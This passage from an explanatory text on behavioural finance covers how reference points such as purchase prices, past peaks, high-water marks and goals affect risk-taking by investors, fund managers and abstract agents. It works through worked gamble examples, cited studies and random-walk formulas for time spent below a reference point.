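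For shares, the peak stands out less when the analysis includes other past prices. In the fullest comparison, being above the purchase price raised the chance of a sale by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for being above the peak and 2.4 points for being above yesterday's price. But each further percent above the peak added 1.5 points, while further gains since yesterday added nothing.

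### Peaks before and after the purchase

Price histories are public, so investors can know about a share's peak even if they bought after it. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested whether a peak affects investors differently if they owned the share at the time. They took each share's highest price in the past year and separated investors who held the share on the day of that high from those who bought it later. For investors who had held it that day, a price above the old high raised the chance of a sale by 3.0 points. It made no detectable difference for those who bought later (−0.15 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.4).

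This looks like regret. An investor who could have sold at the peak may hold on to avoid selling for less, while an investor who bought later never had that chance. But investors may also believe that the peak was the share's true value and that the price will return to it. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested this by studying when people bought more of a share they already owned. People were more likely to buy more the further the share had fallen from its peak, even when the peak came before their original purchase. They were not more likely to do so as the price fell further below what they had paid. So a belief that prices return to their peak seems to influence buying, while having owned the share at its peak seems to influence selling.

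This distinction affects whether advice is likely to stop someone from gambling for resurrection. Someone who knows a bet is poor but takes it because it might bring them back to 140 will probably ignore advice about the odds. Someone who wrongly believes that prices return to their peaks thinks the bet is good, so better information might stop them.

The investors' optimism was mistaken on average. Shares they kept while below the peak trailed the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, by 1.3 percent over the next year, while shares they sold above the peak beat it by 2.0 percent. Holding on therefore cost them about 3.3 percentage points a year, a real loss but far smaller than a series of long shots can produce. These data show reluctance to sell, but none of the investors had to choose between a sure loss and a gamble with a poor average outcome.

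### When several reference points compete

An owner can measure gains and losses from both the purchase price and the peak, and many people see other prices in between. In *Investor Logins and the Disposition Effect*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) used about 8,200 accounts at the same broker to study the price an investor saw when they last looked at their account. These customers logged in about once every five days but traded only about once every 18 days the market was open.

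Their model assumes that an investor with two salient reference points measures gains and losses from the higher one. Suppose a share costs 10, rises to 11 and falls back to 10, and is now equally likely to rise or fall by 1. An investor who didn't check the price when it was 11 is at their reference point, and loss aversion makes them sell. An investor who did check has the same holdings but is 1 below their reference point, where the value function is convex, so they hold.

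The results, again for days on which the investor sold something, show how strongly the two prices interact:

| | No gain since last login | Gain since last login |
|---|---|---|
| No gain since purchase | 15.2% sold | 12.6% sold |
| Gain since purchase | 20.3% sold | 30.1% sold |

A gain since purchase raised the chance of a sale by 17.5 percentage points if the share had also risen since the last login, but by only 5 points if it had not. Across all login days, a much larger set that includes days without a sale, a gain since purchase made almost no difference unless the share had also risen since the last login.

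Investors look more often when the market is up, so the researchers corrected for when people choose to log in. They used the weather to do this, because people are more likely to log in on days with poor visibility, and the estimates hardly changed. Investors also can't choose what the price will be when they look, which makes it less likely that selective looking explains the result.

The rule that only the higher price matters is a good approximation, but the lower price still has some influence. Shares below their last-login price sold 5 points more often when they were above their purchase price, which wouldn't happen if only the higher price mattered. In the peak study, too, a share still below its peak was more likely to be sold once it had passed its purchase price. Both share datasets come from the same broker in the same years and largely the same research team, so they don't confirm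 each other independently. Only the housing data come from a different population.

People may choose the highest price as their reference point, even though it makes them feel worse, because they tend to compare themselves with someone or something better than their present position, as work on goals and social comparison has found. The highest price also makes the original purchase look clever.

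If the example agent looked at its account while it had 140, it measures from 140 and prefers the longer shot, gamble B. If it never looked, it still measures from 100 and prefers gamble A.

### A fee that starts at the peak

Hedge funds, private investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, usually pay their managers a share of any gains above the fund's high-water mark. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross (1998), in *High Water Marks*, calculated that these fees are a claim on a significant proportion of the investors' wealth. If the fee is 20 percent and the fund rises from 100 to 140, the manager collects 8. If the fund then falls to 60, she gives nothing back, but she earns no further fee until it passes 140 again.

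Her contract works like a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price, which pays off when the market price is higher and costs nothing more when it is lower. Each time the fund sets a new high, the manager cashes in one option and receives another with a higher threshold. Such pay is convex, meaning that its graph bends upward at the threshold, and it can reward risk even when the risk doesn't raise the fund's expected return. When the fund is at the mark, a fair coin toss that adds or removes 20 gives her an even chance of a fee of 4, while leaving the money alone gives her nothing.

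This incentive rewards only finishing above the peak, so it can lead to a different choice from the wish to regain it. Take a manager whose fund has 60, whose mark is 140 and who has one bet left before the fund closes. Gamble A would bring the fund to 100 and gamble B to exactly 140, so neither can earn her a fee. She would prefer gamble C, which adds 100 with probability 0.04 and takes away 4.5 otherwise. It loses 0.32 on average but gives her a 4 percent chance of a fee of 4. An agent with the 1992 value function and a reference point of 140 would refuse C, because 20 of the 100 lies above the reference point, where gains add less value.

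### Why the end date matters

The manager takes gamble C because she has only one bet left. She might refuse it if she had later fees to protect. Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, studied a risk-neutral manager who cares only about her fees and has no fixed end date. They found that she invests a constant, limited fraction of the fund in risky assets. They conclude that convex, option-like pay leads to risk-seeking only when the manager also has a finite horizon.

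In a simplified example, a manager can earn a fee of 1 each year by investing carefully. She can also gamble, with an even chance of earning a fee of 3 and an even chance of ruining the fund and losing all later fees. She values money a year from now at 90 percent of money today.

- In her last year, gambling is worth 1.5 and care is worth 1, so she gambles.
- With two years left, gambling now is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.18. Being careful now and gambling next year is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, so she waits.
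- If there is no last year, being careful forever is worth 10. Gambling once and then being careful if the fund survives is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.

The pay is the same in all three cases, and only the future fees at stake differ. In Panageas and Westerfield's model, a bad result leaves the fund open but pushes it further below its mark, so the next fee takes longer to arrive.

The value of the manager's job in that model is proportional to X^η, where X is the fund's current size divided by its mark and η is a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.9, a fund at half its mark is worth 54 percent as much to her as one at the mark. The curve gets steeper as the fund falls, so each further loss of the same size reduces the job's value by more than the last. The 1992 value function instead gets flatter further below its reference point. An agent with the first curve can therefore be careful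 at 60 while an agent with the second takes a long shot, even though both measure from the same peak of 140.

Risk can be limited and still be high. With a 20 percent fee, the model has a solution only if η is above 0.83. For any such η, if the risky asset returns 5 percentage points a year more than cash and has a yearly volatility of 20 percent, the manager would invest at least seven and a half times the fund's value in it, mostly with borrowed money.

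### When the manager can lose the job

Investors often close a fund that has lost too much, and its manager may have other opportunities. Drechsler (2014), in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, added both to the model. The manager cuts risk after losses if her other opportunities are poor, if investors are quick to close the fund, or if management fees (which she receives whatever the results) are high. Otherwise, she takes more risk after losses.

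Two concerns pull her in opposite directions as the fund falls. The next performance fee is further off, which makes her want to hurry back to the mark by taking more risk. Closure is also nearer, which makes her want to take less. In a 2011 draft, Drechsler gives the balance between them as a formula:

share of the fund in risky assets = K × (X − D) / X

Here K is the constant share in Panageas and Westerfield's model, and D depends on the closing point, the outside option and the fees. If D is zero, the share never changes. As the fund falls, the share shrinks if D is positive and grows if D is negative.

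The table applies the formula to a fund that investors close at half its mark, with no management fee and η = 0.95. Each entry is a multiple of K.

| Outside option, as a share of what the job is worth at the mark | Fund at 100% of mark | 80% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 52% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.20 |

The manager with nothing to fall back on starts out more cautious and stops taking risks altogether as closure approaches. The manager with the best outside option takes more risk the nearer she is to losing the fund, but the increase is small. With a 20 percent fee, the formula has a valid solution only if D is above −0.2, so the share at half the mark can exceed the share at the mark by at most about 17 percent. Drechsler calls this gambling, but the risky asset in this model beats cash on average. The manager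 is therefore investing somewhat more in something worth buying, as with the favourable dice in the realization experiments, unlike in bets A, B and C.

Two of his extensions cover ways investors might restrain a manager. If they start withdrawing money faster once the fund has fallen to some level, she raises her risk sharply at that level, because the future of a shrinking fund is worth less to her. She also takes less risk near the mark, to avoid falling that far. If investors instead cap her risk, she may quit after losses, whereas without a cap she always does better by staying and taking more risk.

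*Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure*, a separate model of the same kind of contract, concludes that management fees increase risk-taking because they insure the manager against bad results. In Drechsler's draft, they can either raise or lower risk. A management fee gives the manager a reason to keep the fund open, but it also drains the fund and so makes its future less valuable. In one of his numerical examples, a higher fee raises risk near the mark and lowers it near the closing point. The two models also differ on risk after losses. In the first model, risk rises faster and faster as the fund falls, unless a large drawdown triggers closure, in which case risk either falls steadily or rises and then falls.

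Lan, Wang and Yang (2012), in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, emphasize that borrowing makes large losses more likely, and that large losses lead to withdrawals and forced closure. In their model, a risk-neutral manager borrows less after poor results to improve the fund's chances of survival.

### What hedge funds below their mark do

*Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (Aragon and Nanda, 2012) compares how hedge funds with different contracts behaved after poor performance. Managers were significantly less likely to raise their risk if their bonus depended on a high-water mark, and also less likely if the fund was in little immediate danger of closing or if they had a lot of their own money in it.

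The result for high-water marks supports Panageas and Westerfield, because a manager who must recover past losses before earning a new fee has a lasting reason to avoid losses. If the fee calculation instead resets each year, she has little reason to protect the fund late in a bad year. However, cautious managers may prefer to offer a high-water mark, which could also help explain the result.

In Drechsler, the manager often becomes more careful as closure approaches. This may be compatible with the result for closure if her response depends on whether caution can still save the fund. If the fund closes only at a known level, she can stay above that level by cutting risk. If she expects to lose the fund soon whatever she does, she is like a manager in her last year and has little to lose from a long shot.

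Other studies do find more risk below the mark. *Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts* reports that as funds fall further below it, their later returns become lower on average and more variable, and more of them close. Gambling for resurrection would produce lower and more variable returns, but so could a manager with little skill in a turbulent market, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that managers choose to gamble. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* also reports gambling for resurrection in fund data. It adds that a manager who looks several years ahead has no reason to change risk dramatically near the mark, but may still gamble when the fund's value is very low.

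These findings are compatible if the risk a manager takes depends on how much she still has to lose. A fund a little below its mark with years ahead of it is worth protecting, but one far below its mark and close to collapse may not be.

### A limit on how far the agent may fall

A drawdown limit sets a floor at a fixed share of the high-water mark. The floor rises with every new high and never comes down. Suppose the example agent, which has 60 after a peak of 140, must keep at least 40 percent of its peak. Its floor is 56, so it can lose at most 4. Losing gamble A would leave it with 55 and losing gamble B would leave it with 55.5, so the limit rules out both, however much the agent wants to get back to 140.

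An agent that expects to lose everything at the floor will become careful before it gets there. In the first row of the table above, the formula reduces to a simple rule:

amount in risky assets = K × (current value − floor)

Grossman and Zhou derived a rule of this form in 1993 for an investor who must never lose more than a set fraction of peak wealth. The investor takes risk in proportion to the cushion above the floor. The example agent's cushion has fallen from 84 at its peak to 4, so it would now risk less than 5 percent as much as it did then.

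Under this rule, a higher past peak makes the agent more careful. If it had fallen straight from 100 to 60, its floor would be 40 and its cushion 20, compared with a cushion of 4 after first rising to 140. A higher peak makes an agent less careful if it wants to regain that peak.

The drawback of the limit is that an agent near its floor must turn down good bets as well as bad ones. An even chance of winning 60 or losing 20 would be excellent for the agent with 60, but it could accept only a version one-fifth the size or smaller. Its recovery could therefore be slow, and because the floor never falls, a brief and lucky peak can restrict the agent long afterwards.

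The floor also has to be an outcome the agent wants to avoid. The manager with the best outside option in the table faces closure at half the mark, just like the manager with none, and she increases her risk as she approaches it. A sudden loss can also take an agent past the floor. If the only penalty is a fixed one that it has already incurred, further losses don't add to it, and the agent has little reason to refuse the next long shot.

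## When the reference point is a goal

A peak, a purchase price and an old expectation all come from something the agent has had or believed it would have, but a goal can be higher than any of them. An agent that has always had 100 and now measures from a goal of 140 is 40 below its reference point, just as if it had expected 140. It has lost nothing, but it accepts gamble A (the one-in-ten chance of winning 40), as does the agent that fell from 100 to 60 and still measures from 100.

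### Falling short without losing anything

Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argued in *Goals as Reference Points* that a goal acts as the reference point in Kahneman and Tversky's value function. It divides outcomes into gains and losses, and people show loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity around it. Collins retells one of their scenarios in *Reference dependence*. Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39. Each gets very tired after 35 and stops. Both have beaten their usual number by ten, but Sally should feel pleased and Trish disappointed.

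If we apply the 1992 function to sit-ups, purely as an illustration, Sally's result is worth 3.4 and Trish's −7.6. The function also predicts that Trish would try harder to do a 36th sit-up, which is worth 1.70 to her but only 0.73 to Sally, who has already passed her goal.

A goal also differs from an expectation in Kőszegi and Rabin's sense, because people often set goals they will probably miss. Sackett, Wu and colleagues asked runners at 15 large American marathons for their target times. About 86 percent had one, and only about a quarter of those beat it. So a runner who measures her time against a hopeful target can feel a loss even when she expected the result.

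### Whether goals make people take risks

In *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (2009), Larrick, Heath and Wu gave some people a specific, challenging goal and told others to do their best, the standard comparison in goal-setting research. People told only to do their best have no fixed level to fall short of. The people with specific goals took more risk, both in negotiations and in other decisions.

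In a negotiation, holding out for more is the risky choice. Suppose a seller can accept 60 now or insist on 100 and risk getting nothing. A seller who cared only about the average payment would insist if the chance of success were above 60 percent. With the 1992 function and no probability weighting, a seller who counts any payment as a gain needs a chance of about 64 percent, while one whose goal is 100 needs only about 55 percent.

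When the chance of success is between 60 and 64 percent, the goal leads this seller to take a good bet that she would otherwise have refused, but between 55 and 60 percent it leads her to take a bad one. Taking more risk to reach a goal is therefore not always gambling for resurrection.

The extra risk people take below a goal may have a cause other than convexity. Mellers and Yin (2023) propose in *Reference-Point Theory* that people choosing between a sure thing and a gamble use the sure thing as their reference point, and that their feelings about it determine how they weigh gains and losses. In one experiment, 776 people imagined choosing between a job with a guaranteed feature, such as a $50,000 salary, and a riskier job that might turn out better or worse by the same amount. Other participants faced a less attractive sure thing, such as $30,000. Across their studies, people who felt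 good about the sure thing were often loss averse, while those who felt bad about it often gave more weight to gains.

On this account, an agent that has 60 and wants 100 would still measure from 60, and the goal would matter because it makes having 60 feel bad. The two accounts predict different choices in the running example. If gains count somewhat more than losses and value is otherwise linear, an agent measuring from 60 prefers gamble B (the one-in-twenty chance of winning 80) to A whether its goal is 100 or 140, because B has the same average winnings and smaller average losses. An agent with the 1992 function and a reference point of 100 prefers A, whose prize just reaches the goal.

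People can also choose cautious goals. Bhargava and Hyde (2023) studied 20,133 employees at 18 large firms who picked a goal and earned a reward only if they reached it. Nearly half chose a lower goal than the one that would have paid best on average, which cost them 46 percent of their potential rewards. A later version, *Partition at Your Own Risk* (2023), again found that nearly half aimed too low. Unlike the marathon runners, these employees lost their reward if they missed their goal, which may be why they were less optimistic. An agent that picks its own goal therefore doesn't always start far below it, but an agent whose employer sets the goal can't choose a lower one.

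### Marathon runners and round numbers

Marathon times give clear evidence that goals affect effort. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences: Evidence from Marathon Runners*, collected more than 9.5 million finishing times (nearly 9.8 million in the published version). Many runners finish just before a round number, whereas the distribution of times would be smooth if they cared equally about every minute. In the working version, 51.4 percent more runners finished in the minute before three hours than in the minute after. At four hours, the difference was 29.6 percent.

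The round number seems to matter to the runners themselves. Prize money can't explain the pattern, since the slowest prize winner at the 2013 Chicago Marathon was in the top 2 percent of finishers. Runners also respond much more to the time since they crossed the start line, which they can follow on their own watches, than to the time since the official start. Allen and colleagues couldn't rule out that some runners want to impress other people, but even then somebody would be judging the result by its distance from a round number. They found very little evidence that runners aim at their time from an earlier running of the same race, which would be the natural status quo reference point.

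Part of the bunching comes from planning and part from effort near the end. Over the last 2.195 kilometres, runners on course to finish just under a round-number time were more likely to speed up and less likely to slow down.

These data measure effort and give no direct evidence about gambling. The model that Allen and colleagues use leaves out risk preferences. A runner who sprints to finish in 3:59 gets that time through effort, without choosing whether to take a long shot. To predict gambling from these times, we need to know the shape of the value function around the goal, which finishing times alone don't determine.

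### A kink or a jump

The value function has a kink at the goal if it is steeper below the goal than above it, as loss aversion implies. It has a jump if reaching the goal adds a fixed amount of value. If the goal is 100 and an agent is at 60, getting to 99 is nearly as good as getting to 100 when there is only a kink, but a jump can make the last unit matter more than the 39 before it.

Allen and colleagues found that either loss aversion or a jump in satisfaction at the goal, combined with diminishing sensitivity, could produce the bunching in marathon times. Markle, Wu and colleagues asked runners how satisfied they were and compared the answers with how far each had finished from their goal. They found both, along with diminishing sensitivity. If people's choices follow their satisfaction, both matter, but nobody in the study chose between gambles.

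Several theories of risky choice include something like a jump. In the psychologist Lola Lopes's security-potential/aspiration theory, people care about the chance of reaching their aspiration level as well as about the overall spread of outcomes. The economists Diecidue and van de Ven (2008) added a jump to expected utility theory. In its simplest form, the value of a gamble becomes

average utility + bonus × probability of reaching the goal

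A bonus like this can make an agent gamble without a convex loss region. Suppose the agent with 60 values money linearly but also gets a bonus for reaching 100. Gamble A loses 0.5 on average and gives a 10 percent chance of the bonus, so the agent accepts if the bonus is worth more than 5. Loss aversion alone would not make it accept.

The jump also changes which gambles the agent accepts. With a goal of 120, an agent with the 1992 function refuses both gambles, because A's prize falls 20 short of the goal and B's exceeds it by 20. An agent that cares only about reaching 120 takes B, because A can't reach the goal and exceeding it does no harm.

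Such an agent would also risk terrible losses, because a pure jump makes it indifferent to how much it loses once it has missed the goal. It would prefer an 11 percent chance of moving from 60 to 100, with the loss of everything otherwise, to gamble A's 10 percent chance, even though A risks only 5. An agent with the 1992 function and a reference point of 100 would refuse the all-or-nothing bet, which it values at −115, compared with −58 for keeping 60. A kink instead makes the agent too willing to risk small sums.

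### The best way to chase a target

In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how someone who cares only about reaching a target should bet. The gambler can stake any amount up to what she has on an even-money bet that she wins less than half the time. Dubins and Savage proved that she can't do better than bold play, which means staking everything she has or the amount that would bring her exactly to the target, whichever is smaller.

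Suppose the agent has 60, needs 100 and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where it wins with probability 18/38. Bold play begins with a stake of 40. If the agent wins, it has 100 and stops. If it loses, it has 20 and stakes all of it. If it wins that bet, it has 40 and again stakes everything. A second win brings it to 80, where it needs to stake only 20. If it loses that last bet, it is back at 60, where it started.

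Let Q be the chance of success from 60, p = 18/38 and q = 20/38. The agent can win at once, or it can lose, win twice and then face the bet at 80. So

Q = p + q × p² × (p + q × Q)

which gives Q = 0.565, or about 56 percent. The table compares this with betting a fixed amount each time until the agent has either 100 or nothing.

| Stake | Chance of reaching 100 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
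| 1 each time | 1.5% | 1,112 |
| 5 each time | 35.2% | 472 |
| 10 each time | 47.2% | 243 |
| 20 each time | 53.6% | 122 |
| bold play | 56.5% | 67 |

The last column explains the rest of the table. The agent loses an average of 1/19 of every unit it stakes, however it arranges its bets. If it ends with either 100 or nothing, its average final amount is 100 times its chance of success, so each unit it loses on average lowers that chance by one percentage point. Bold play works because it stakes the least money in an unfavourable game. In a fair game, the chance of success would be 60 percent in every row.

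If the odds are reversed, so that the agent wins 20 times in 38, cautious play works better. An agent making unit bets then reaches 100 with a probability of 99.8 percent, compared with 63.5 percent for bold play. Wanting to reach a target makes an agent reckless only if it has no favorable bets or too little time to use them.

Some roulette bets do better than bold play on red. A single number pays 35 to 1 and loses the same amount on average per unit staked as red does. The agent can start by staking about 1.14 on one number and raise the stake after each loss, so that a win would always bring it to 100. When it no longer has enough for that, it stakes whatever is left. Its chance of reaching 100 is then nearly 58 percent, because it often gets there before it has staked much. An agent that only wants to reach a target therefore prefers long shots, even without a convex loss region or distorted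 probabilities. Engineers can give a learning program the same objective.

An agent with a kink in its value function can stop after an early loss, while an agent that cares only about reaching 100 keeps betting until it has won or has nothing left. With the 1992 function and a reference point of 100, the agent with the kink also starts by betting 40 of its 60 on red, because the bet is worth −56.0 and keeping the 60 is worth −57.8. If it loses, it stops with 20, because stopping is worth −106.4 and the next bet is worth −107.3, or −107.1 if it plans to continue with bold play to the end.

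### Goals out of reach and goals already met

With the 1992 function, an impossible goal makes an agent indifferent to modest prizes rather than desperate. An agent that has 60 and a goal of 1,000 refuses gambles A and B because the value curve is almost straight over their range and both lose on average.

The agent would still accept a different long shot. With an exponent of 0.88, it accepts a small-stake bet whose prize exactly reaches the goal if the average winnings are at least about 88 percent of the average losses. This threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the goal. Gamble A, at 89 percent, barely passes from 40 below the goal, and a bet with the same ratio and a prize of 940 would pass from 940 below. Moving the goal further away therefore makes the agent want a larger prize, but not accept a lower ratio of average winnings to average losses.

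If only reaching the goal counts and no available option can reach it, the agent has no reason to prefer keeping its 60 to losing it. In practice, people in that position probably care about other things too, and may give up on the goal. The value function also predicts less effort when the goal is far away. Someone 30 sit-ups short of a goal gains 1.32 from doing one more, compared with 1.70 for Trish, who is four short.

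*Performance Incentives in Education* (Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström, 2025) reports a field experiment that paid university students for achieving particular grades. The incentives lowered performance, especially among weaker students with high goals. Survey answers suggest that goals mismatched to these students' abilities distorted their reference points and expectations. Letting students choose their own goals reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. The result is about effort rather than risk-taking, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher target always motivates people.

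Once an agent has met its goal, a kink makes it cautious. If the agent has 60 and its goal was 50, keeping the money is worth 7.6 under the 1992 function and each gamble is worth about 6.9. With a jump, the choice depends on how far the agent is above its goal. If the goal was 58, losing either gamble would put the agent back below it, so an agent that cares only about the goal refuses both. If the goal was 50, the agent can lose 5 and still be above it, so it doesn't care whether it plays.

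### How goals move after failure and success

Allen and colleagues found that some runners who could no longer reach their original target switched to a slower round number during the race. The θ rule, by contrast, moves the reference point gradually. A runner who gives up on four hours may start aiming for 4:10, an easier goal that she still has to work for, so she remains below her reference point.

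Lowering the goal would only partly protect an agent from long shots. If the agent with 60 lowers its goal from 100 to 80, it refuses gamble A but narrowly accepts a half-size version. The lower goal reduces the size of the bad bets the agent will take, as settling a loss did, but the agent will still take some.

If the goal rises after every success, the agent may never get out of the loss region. An agent that reaches 140 and at once aims for 180 is 40 below its reference point again, although it has never been richer. There is some evidence that people don't raise their goals so quickly. Owsley, Wu and Rowsey (2023), in *The Dynamics of Motivation in Goal Pursuit*, analysed high school races in the United States from 2009 to 2019. In the boys' 1,600 metres, where five minutes is the obvious target, they compared runners whose new personal best was slightly under five minutes with those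 whose new best was slightly over.

Runners who had narrowly beaten five minutes were 4.0 percentage points less likely to improve in their next race than those who had narrowly missed it, and 2.8 points less likely to run in it. They were also 3.4 points less likely to improve over the rest of the season. The two groups were almost equally fast, so the difference probably comes from having passed the target. If the successful runners had immediately adopted a harder goal, they should have been at least as motivated as the others. The effect didn't last, which would fit a goal that moves up after a pause, but motivation could also recover without a new goal. Owsley and colleagues found that a model with a fixed reference point could explain why runners bunch just under five minutes, but not why beating the target affects the next race.

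These results come from effort in races and don't give a rate at which goals move. Economic theorists usually assume one. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998), by Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo, models two players who repeat a simple game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each player has an aspiration level and repeats their last action if its payoff was at least that high. Otherwise they may switch, with a probability that rises with the shortfall. The aspiration then moves part of the way toward the latest payoff, as in the θ rule, with an occasional random disturbance.

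If aspirations move slowly enough and disturbances are rare enough, the players end up cooperating most of the time. Slow adaptation helps here because players who stay dissatisfied with a poor result keep trying something else. In the model, disappointed players change what they do, but they don't necessarily prefer riskier actions. Whether an unmet aspiration is useful therefore depends on the alternatives. It can push players out of mutual defection toward something better, but an agent whose only alternatives are gambles A and B would do better to be satisfied with 60.

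How an employer adjusts targets can also change how workers respond to them. If the employer raises the target after every good year, workers have a reason to hold back so that next year's target stays low. If the employer never lowers it after a bad year, workers who fell short stay below it until their results recover, and any long shot big enough to close the gap will look better to them than it should.

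## How long each rule keeps the agent below its reference point

A worker whose target never comes down may spend years below it, while one whose reference point is last month's pay is rarely below it for long. To compare the rules fairly, we apply each to the same kind of gains and losses. The simplest kind is a random walk, in which the agent's wealth changes at each step by a random amount with average μ (the drift) and standard deviation σ (the typical size of a step). The gap is the reference point minus the agent's wealth, so it is negative when the agent is above its reference point.

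The examples use σ = 5, with zero drift unless another value is given. The formulas treat the walk as continuous, which is accurate when it has many small steps. An agent that measures from the status quo and updates at once (θ = 1) always has a gap of zero, so it needs no formula.

### A reference point that never moves

Suppose the agent always measures from its starting wealth. Without drift it is below that level half the time on average, which might suggest that it keeps crossing back and forth. Usually it doesn't. The arcsine law gives the chance that the share of time spent below is at most x:

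chance = (2/π) × arcsin(√x)

The agent has a 20 percent chance of spending more than nine-tenths of the time below its start, and the same chance of spending more than nine-tenths above it. It has only a 13 percent chance of spending between 40 and 60 percent of the time below. These chances are the same for a walk of any length. After t steps the agent is typically about σ√t from its start, so later excursions are larger and take longer to undo.

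An agent that is 40 below a fixed level has an even chance of returning to it within about 140 steps. The average wait is infinite, because a few walks take extremely long. The average distance from the start grows as σ√(2t/π), reaching about 40 after 100 steps.

With an upward drift of 0.5 per step, the agent spends an average total of σ²/(2μ²), or 50 steps, below its starting point. With a downward drift of the same size, it may never recover. *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (2014) includes the formula for the chance of ever climbing a distance d against a downward drift, e^(−2|μ|d/σ²). The chance is 20 percent for a climb of 40 and 4 percent for a climb of 80.

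### A reference point that follows

Adaptation limits the gap. After a single loss, the gap shrinks by a fraction θ at each step, so it halves in about ln 2/θ steps. With θ = 0.1, a gap of 40 falls to 20 in about seven steps and to 5 in about twenty.

A steady decline reopens the gap at every step. If wealth falls by 2 per step, the gap grows until θ × gap = 2, when adaptation closes as much of the gap as each loss adds. With θ = 0.1, the agent ends up 20 below its reference point and stays there as long as the decline lasts. In general, the lasting gap is the loss per step divided by θ, measured just before the reference point moves.

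In a driftless random walk, the agent is below its reference point half the time, whether that point is fixed or moving. With a moving one, though, its average shortfall while below settles at σ/√(πθ) instead of continuing to grow, and is 8.9 when θ = 0.1.

If the agent adapts at different rates to gains and losses, it can spend most of its time below even though its wealth has no tendency to fall. Hu and Xi (2020), in *Parameter estimation for threshold Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes from discrete observations*, give the long-run distribution of a process that is pulled back to a level at one rate from above and at another from below. The gap behaves in exactly this way, and adding up the part of their distribution on the losing side gives

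share of time below = √θ(gain) / (√θ(gain) + √θ(loss))

An agent that absorbs gains four times as fast as losses is below its reference point two-thirds of the time, because the reference point rises quickly after each gain and is still high when the next loss comes. With the rates from the Ohio State questionnaire, 0.71 for gains and 0.42 for losses, the agent is below its reference point about 57 percent of the time.

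The average shortfall while below is σ/√(πθ(loss)), which doesn't depend on how fast the agent adapts to gains. An agent with rates of 0.4 for gains and 0.1 for losses therefore has the same average shortfall, 8.9, as one that adapts at 0.1 in both directions, but it is below its reference point more often.

### The peak as an extreme case

If the agent adapts fully to gains (θ = 1) and not at all to losses (θ = 0), its reference point is the high-water mark, which rises to every new high and never comes down. The formulas approach this case gradually as the loss rate falls toward zero. With a gain rate of 1 and a loss rate of 0.01, the agent is below its reference point 91 percent of the time, by an average of 28. With a loss rate of 0.0001, it is below 99 percent of the time, by an average of 282.

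In the long run, a driftless agent is almost always below its peak but below its starting point only about half the time. Its average gap from the peak after t steps is σ√(2t/π), the same as its average distance from the start in either direction. The time of the peak also follows the arcsine law, so after 100 steps there is a 20 percent chance that the agent set its record in the first ten.

*Probability distribution of drawdowns in risky investments* (Maslov and Zhang, 1999) shows that when the drift is upward, the gap stops growing and settles into an exponential distribution with an average of σ²/(2μ), which is 25 for a drift of 0.5. If the drift is downward, the agent will probably never beat an early peak, and the gap keeps growing.

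Even a successful agent can spend a lot of time far below its peak. Maslov and Zhang consider an investor who keeps a constant fraction of their wealth in a risky asset and measures drawdown as the ratio of peak wealth to present wealth. The Kelly fraction, which the physicist John Kelly derived, makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an investor who uses it, the peak is more than y times present wealth with probability 1/y. They therefore have less than half their peak wealth half the time, and 43 percent of the time they are at least as far down, in proportion, as the agent that fell from 140 to 60. Investing half the Kelly fraction cuts the time spent below half the peak to 12.5 percent, but it also reduces the growth rate by a quarter.

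A drawdown of a given size a takes a while to arrive. The average wait for the first one is a²/σ² without drift and

(σ² × e^(2μa/σ²) − σ² − 2μa) / (2μ²)

with it. A drawdown of 80 takes an average of 256 steps to appear without drift and about 1,017 with an upward drift of 0.5.

### Old beliefs and fixed goals

An agent that measures from what it expected L steps ago is below its reference point only because of surprises in those L steps. Drift that it foresaw doesn't put it below, even if the drift is steeply downward. On a random walk without drift, the agent is below half the time, by an average of σ√(2L/π), which is 4 when L is one step and about 13 when L is ten. An agent that doesn't foresee a decline falls short by an extra L times the drift.

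A goal stays where it is until the agent reaches it or revises it. An agent that starts 40 short has a 42 percent chance of reaching the goal within 100 steps. Agents that have not reached it by then are an average of 69 below it, further away than when they started. Because the walk has no drift, the average gap over all agents stays at 40 if those who reach the goal stop there. The 58 percent who have not reached it must therefore have an average gap of 40/0.58, or about 69.

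People may well keep a goal through several decisions. In *Aspirations as reference points* (2012), 172 people stated a personal aspiration level and then made six risky choices in a row. That level was their main reference point.

The table puts the rules side by side for a driftless walk with σ = 5.

| Rule | Share of time below | Average shortfall while below | After a single loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
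| Status quo, θ = 1 | none | 0 | no gap |
| Fixed at the start | half on average, often nearly all or none | 40 at step 100, and growing | stays until wealth recovers |
| θ = 0.1 | half | 8.9 | halves in about 7 steps |
| θ = 0.4 after gains, 0.1 after losses | two-thirds | 8.9 | halves in about 7 steps |
| Peak | nearly all | 40 at step 100, and growing | stays until a new high |
| Beliefs one step old | half | 4 | gone after one step |
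| Goal 40 above the start | all, until reached | 69 at step 100, and growing | stays until reached or revised |

### One path under seven rules

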